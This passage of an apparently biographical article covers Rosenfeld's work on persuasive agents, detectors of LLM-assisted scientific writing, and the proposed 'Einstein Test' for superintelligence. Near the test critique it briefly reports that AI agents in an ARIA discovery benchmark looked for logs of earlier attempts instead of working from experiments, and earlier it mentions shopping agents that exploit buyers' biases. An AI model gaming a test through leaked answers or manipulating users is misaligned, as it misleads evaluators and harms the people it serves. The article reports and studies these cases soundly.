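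The researchers had also chosen between two styles of explanation based on how users responded. One listed the features that had most influenced the algorithm's choice. The other listed the features that best distinguished the people a user had written to from those the user had only viewed. They adopted the second because users were more satisfied with it and, surprisingly, found it more transparent. They cite earlier findings that specific features make an explanation effective even when those features are not the real reason for the recommendation.

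A higher acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show that advice is good for the person who receives it. The problem is more obvious when the agent has its own goal, as in *Adaptive Advice in Automobile Climate Control Systems*, a 2015 paper by Rosenfeld, Azaria, Kraus and two others. The climate-control agent tries to save energy while the driver wants to be comfortable, and Rosenfeld describes these goals as partially conflicting. The experiment had 45 drivers in three groups, and he presents the energy they used as the measure of success. Some drivers may be glad to accept a slightly warmer car to save energy, but energy use alone can't show whether they are.

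Rosenfeld's lecture also covers shopping agents, designed by other researchers, that exploit buyers' biases by controlling when and in what order they display prices. His book with Kraus discusses ethics.

Rosenfeld and Kraus built the agents in the flu chats to offer arguments that users would find satisfactory. They left persuasion to future work and didn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed. Their *Strategical Argumentative Agent for Human Persuasion*, presented at a European AI conference in 2016, addressed persuasion directly.

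Language models have since made much of the 2016 method unnecessary. The flu agents chose from a list of 40 arguments and relied on a human expert to recognize each argument as people typed. The most successful agent also needed earlier conversations on the same topic. A language model can follow a discussion on almost any topic and write its own replies. This increases the ethical difficulty, because nobody has checked the arguments in advance, as the researchers could with a list of 40.

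### Learning, specifications and negotiation

Rosenfeld, Taylor and Kraus studied tabular reinforcement learning, in which a program keeps a separate estimate for every action in every situation and so normally has to try each one many times. If a person points out that two situations are similar, the program can use what it learns in one to update its estimate for the other. This saves time when the person is right, but spreads errors when the situations only look alike.

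Rosenfeld and Harel wrote *Labor Division with Movable Walls* (2019), a five-page "Blue Sky Idea" paper, with Assaf Marron, Moshe Vardi and Gera Weiss. It combines executable specifications, which are descriptions of a system's behavior that a computer can run, with search and machine learning.

Rosenfeld returned to strategic behavior in *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences* (2024), with Noam Hazon, Sefi Erlich and Kraus. dblp lists it as a theoretical analysis with a human study. Ordinal preferences rank outcomes without showing how much someone prefers one to another. A negotiator may know, for example, that the other side prefers an early delivery to a discount, but not how large a discount would reverse that preference. An agent that needs only rankings requires less information from people than the expected-utility models in the 2018 book, which need a number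 for every outcome.

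## Language models, scientific writing and a test for superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

Around 2020, Rosenfeld began to study how scientists publish. dblp lists his papers on biomedical publishing during the pandemic, authorship disputes and new ways to measure academic excellence. With Shir Aviv-Reuven, he compared how the citation databases Web of Science and Scopus sort journals into subjects. They found irregularities within each database and discrepancies between the two. His study with Lazebnik of writing styles is also relevant to detecting ChatGPT use from style, because a scholar's style can change without AI.

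### Detecting machine-assisted writing

Most publishers require authors to acknowledge help from a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, but few authors do. In *Detecting LLM-assisted writing in scientific communication* (2024), Lazebnik and Rosenfeld tested whether software could detect undeclared LLM use. They collected 11 papers that credited ChatGPT, one of them by Lazebnik himself, and matched each with an earlier paper by the same first author. To measure false alarms, they added 1,094 papers from 2022 or earlier, which they assumed to be free of LLM text.

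They compared four published detectors with their own, called LAW. It represents a paper's style as a list of numbers and calculates how much the author's style usually changed between papers before ChatGPT. If a new paper's style differs by more than the average change plus one standard deviation, LAW prompts an LLM to write a whole manuscript from the paper's title and abstract. LAW then labels the paper LLM-assisted if the author's style has shifted toward that of the generated manuscript.

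| Detector | Correct, out of 22 papers | False alarms among 1,094 older papers |
|---|---|---|
| LLMDet | 12 | 17.2% |
| DetectLLM | 13 | 13.8% |
| ZipPy | 14 | 9.7% |
| ConDA | 14 | 8.8% |
| LAW | 16 | 3.1% |

Guessing would get about 11 of the 22 papers right. The differences in the middle column aren't statistically significant, and Lazebnik and Rosenfeld tuned the detectors' thresholds on the same 22 papers, which probably inflates the scores. The evidence on false alarms is stronger, because LAW did significantly better than three of the four other detectors.

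LAW needs several papers that an author wrote before ChatGPT, so it doesn't work for newcomers. It also gets harder to use every year, because an author's recent papers may contain LLM text. Lazebnik and Rosenfeld acknowledge both problems and disclose that they used ChatGPT to improve their own wording.

DetectLLM also did poorly in a later test, reported in *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025). It flagged 17 of 100 original abstracts as AI-written, and 18 of 100 after the DeepSeek model had polished them.

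Rosenfeld and Lazebnik also studied whether LLMs have recognizable styles. In *Whose LLM is it Anyway?* (2024), they compared the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard to 5,000 questions on subjects such as finance, medicine and computer science. They measured the vocabulary, parts of speech, grammatical structure and sentiment of the 15,000 answers, then trained a standard classifier to identify which model wrote each one.

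They report an accuracy of 88%, compared with 33% for a random guess. The classifier recognized 82% of GPT-3.5's answers, 84% of GPT-4's and 89% of Bard's. Those three figures average 85%, so the 88% may be slightly too high. Bard was the easiest to recognize, partly because it used personal pronouns more than twice as often as the other two. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues later reached 97.1% with five chatbots by fine-tuning a language model for the task.

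Rosenfeld and Lazebnik pointed out that a detector trained on one LLM's text has difficulty with another's. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) found that this is still a serious obstacle. They had 23 LLMs rewrite 4,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and set their detectors to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Detectors trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Llama 4 but only 3.8% of those by the next Meta model, Muse-Glimmer. Detection carried over best between models with similar vocabularies.

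Adding the new model's text to the training data only partly solves the problem. A single detector trained on text from all 23 models still missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 separate detectors caught nearly everything but flagged 12% of human-written abstracts. Pangram, a commercial detector, had a false-positive rate of only one in 5,000 but missed 80% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram in 2026 to reject 178 submissions to one track without review. A conference that rejects papers this way needs a detector with few false positives, but a paper that passes may still be largely machine-written.

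Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of LLM help by December 2025. They cite Lazebnik and Rosenfeld's results as evidence that detectors are inaccurate, and instead search more than a million papers for words that LLMs overuse. Their method measures how common LLM writing is but can't identify individual papers that contain it. Because LLM help is so common, its use in a particular paper is weak evidence about the author's honesty.

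### The Einstein test

In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) propose testing an AI by giving it the knowledge available before a great discovery and checking whether it can make the discovery itself. Benrimoh is the corresponding author and Rosenfeld is the third author.

The paper is about superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far above the human level in every domain. Benrimoh and colleagues worry that nobody will recognize a system's potential for superintelligence until it is already superintelligent. They use the history of science to find a milestone that would show this potential earlier.

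Benrimoh and colleagues call the discoveries they have in mind creative and disruptive insights. Someone who read everything written before and after such an insight could easily show that its concepts were essentially absent before it and led to major changes afterward. An insight can be the work of many people over many years, as quantum mechanics was. The researchers exclude discoveries made by chance, such as penicillin, or by exhaustive search, which is how they classify the periodic table. They also limit the test to physics and mathematics, where experts can check whether two differently worded theories are equivalent.

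Their main example is special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and motion. The test has six steps:

1. The developers specify their AI and how they will train it. A committee checks that nothing in the procedure favors a particular answer.
2. The committee reveals the discovery, in this case special relativity. The developers may not fine-tune the system for it.
3. The committee supplies all the information available before the 1905 paper and nothing from later. It can add simulated sensory experience.
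4. The developers train the AI on this material, again under supervision. The AI can return to the data and retrain itself during the test.
5. The AI receives questions that were open at the time, such as how to explain the behavior of light. Historians help to write them so that they don't hint at the answer.
6. A separate team answers the AI's requests for experimental results, if the experiment was possible at the time. The AI can also invent new apparatus, but the team may refuse an experiment that costs far more than the original discovery required.

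The AI passes if it produces ideas equivalent to special relativity or that include it. It fails if its answer is wrong or incomplete, or if it gives up. Benrimoh and colleagues want giving up to be a real option, so the questions shouldn't suggest that an answer exists.

Systems that reproduce historical discoveries would then enter a prospective phase, in which they would train on everything known today and work on unsolved problems. They would start with mathematics and physics, where people can verify the answers, and then try political or biomedical problems, which may have several good solutions.

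### What a pass or a failure would mean

Benrimoh and colleagues argue that a system that passed the test would have matched one of the greatest achievements of human thought, and so might be able to surpass such achievements. They add that anyone who denied the system was creative would have to explain why Einstein was creative. They think one success would be remarkable, and five or ten would be extraordinary.

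They treat failure as much weaker evidence. AI usually benefits from large amounts of data, and far less was available in 1905 than today, so a system could fail the test and still make great discoveries with modern data. But they argue that people reach human-level intelligence with much less text than an LLM needs. If the design of the brain explains this, a well-designed AI should manage with the older data too. They therefore expect at least some future superintelligent systems to pass.

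A pass is strong evidence only if the system had no hints, but one of the paper's sample questions includes a hint. The AI has to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed time dilation in 1905, and it is a prediction of special relativity, so the question reveals part of the theory.

A fairer question would concern the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes. The experimenters split a beam of light along two perpendicular paths. They expected the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light, to cause a difference in travel time, but they didn't find it. Historians would also have to be careful with Einstein's recollections. According to *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902* (2026), he later presented special relativity as if it had emerged almost naturally from problems in electrodynamics,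 and left out the physicist Hendrik Lorentz's contribution.

The sixth step can also leak information. If the team refuses an experiment because the original discovery didn't need it, the AI can infer that an answer exists and that evidence that is easier to get is enough. Stray files are another risk. In early runs of a discovery benchmark by ARIA (2026), a British research agency, AI agents sometimes looked for logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules from new experiments.

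*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives a reason not to test an existing LLM with the subject disguised, even though this would be much cheaper than training a new one. In that experiment, an LLM had to pick which of two rival theories reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% of the time, no better than chance, with the names replaced. For relativity, however, it was right every time even without the names, because the algebra is recognizable. Training a new system on old text avoids this problem, provided the text really is old.

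Lorentz's work also makes it difficult to judge whether an answer is equivalent to Einstein's. By 1904 Lorentz had much of the mathematics of special relativity, but he kept the ether, which Einstein dropped. If the committee judges only the equations, an AI could produce most of what is required by restating Lorentz's work, which would be in its training data. If the committee also requires a new view of space and time, it has to decide what counts as one, which formal equivalence doesn't settle.

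The largest gap in the argument is that one discovery doesn't show general ability. Einstein wasn't superintelligent, and a machine that matched him in physics might be poor at politics or medicine. Several successes would make luck a less likely explanation, but they would still all be in physics and mathematics. Only the last part of the prospective phase tests anything broader. The paper partly accounts for this by calling the proposal a test of "SI candidacy" and claiming only that a pass would strongly indicate the possibility of superintelligence.

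In May 2026, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld published a shorter, more modest version of the proposal with Harel and the computer scientist Peter Stone. It presents the test as a measure of whether AI can produce transformative science, and lets experts decide how many discoveries a system must reproduce. It still uses time dilation as a sample question.

### Models from the past

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training an AI on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Zhang (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?") that several groups have built models that could be used for such tests, and that the results so far are mostly failures.

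Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One answer described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea of photons. More often, the output imitated the language of old physics books without explaining the evidence.

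Hla's experiment was easier than the Einstein test in one respect, because he also gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment, a starting point for general relativity. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, on Hugging Face, describes a model, apparently from the same project, that was trained further to reason about observations that contradict 19th-century physics. The Einstein test would not allow such training if the developers aimed it at a particular discovery.

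The closest match to Benrimoh and colleagues' example is a model whose training text ends just before special relativity. Hugging Face's *GPT-1905* lists 3.29 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and about 40 billion tokens (word pieces) of training data. The text is all in English, although Einstein and many of the physicists he read wrote in German. Because the model is so small and its training data lacks so much of the relevant physics, a failure would reveal little about what a larger model could do.

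Larger collections of old text are harder to keep free of modern text. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, according to Willison's *Introducing talkie* (2026). Yet Zhang reports that it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly, because historical texts can carry the wrong date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to check for such leaks by asking a model about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest contamination. But a model could pass this check even if its training data included a single modern page about relativity.

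Some researchers doubt that larger models would do better. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that LLMs can generalize from many examples and derive conclusions from premises, but can't invent the premises of a new theory. Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by generalizing, and nobody can deduce a theory's premises. Zahavy accepts that an LLM could plausibly do the later mathematics if someone supplied Einstein's premises.

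### A conjecture disproved in 2026

The historical models struggled, but in May 2026 AI trained on modern knowledge disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang quotes the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who calls this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. Mullainathan adds that the advance still combined ideas already in the literature, unlike Einstein's leap.

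This result closely resembles the first part of the prospective phase. The AI had access to modern knowledge, the problem was unsolved and mathematicians could check the answer. It also avoids the worst weakness of the historical test, since no disproof existed to leak into the training data.

Erdős had already stated the conjecture, so the AI only had to settle whether it was true. In the historical test, an AI in Einstein's position in 1905 would instead have to decide which assumptions about space and time to abandon.

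Benrimoh and colleagues expected systems to reproduce old discoveries before attempting new ones, but progress has come in the opposite order. The disproof is much stronger evidence for AI's mathematical ability than the failures of small historical models are against it. But the disproof doesn't show that AI can replace the basic concepts of a science, and it doesn't test the political and biomedical part of the prospective phase.

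### Risk and regulation

Benrimoh and colleagues discuss the dangers of superintelligence only briefly. They warn that it could concentrate power in the hands of those who control it and worsen inequality and geopolitical instability. They consider benchmarks to "detect, evaluate, and regulate" its development imperative because societies struggle to adapt to rapid technological change. They don't propose a law or a regulator, or discuss a system that escapes its owners' control. They are also hopeful about what such systems could discover.

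The Einstein test would be a poor safety threshold on its own. By the paper's own reasoning, a system that failed could still become superintelligent. A system could also be dangerous without being able to rediscover relativity, for example by helping people attack computer networks. A regulator could use a pass as a reason for closer scrutiny but couldn't treat a failure as a sign of safety.

Rosenfeld also co-wrote a 2021 editorial with Benrimoh and others on the safety, effectiveness and explainability of AI in healthcare. His personal views on AI risk, alignment and regulation more generally are unknown, because he has no known interviews, opinion pieces or signed statements on them in Hebrew or English.
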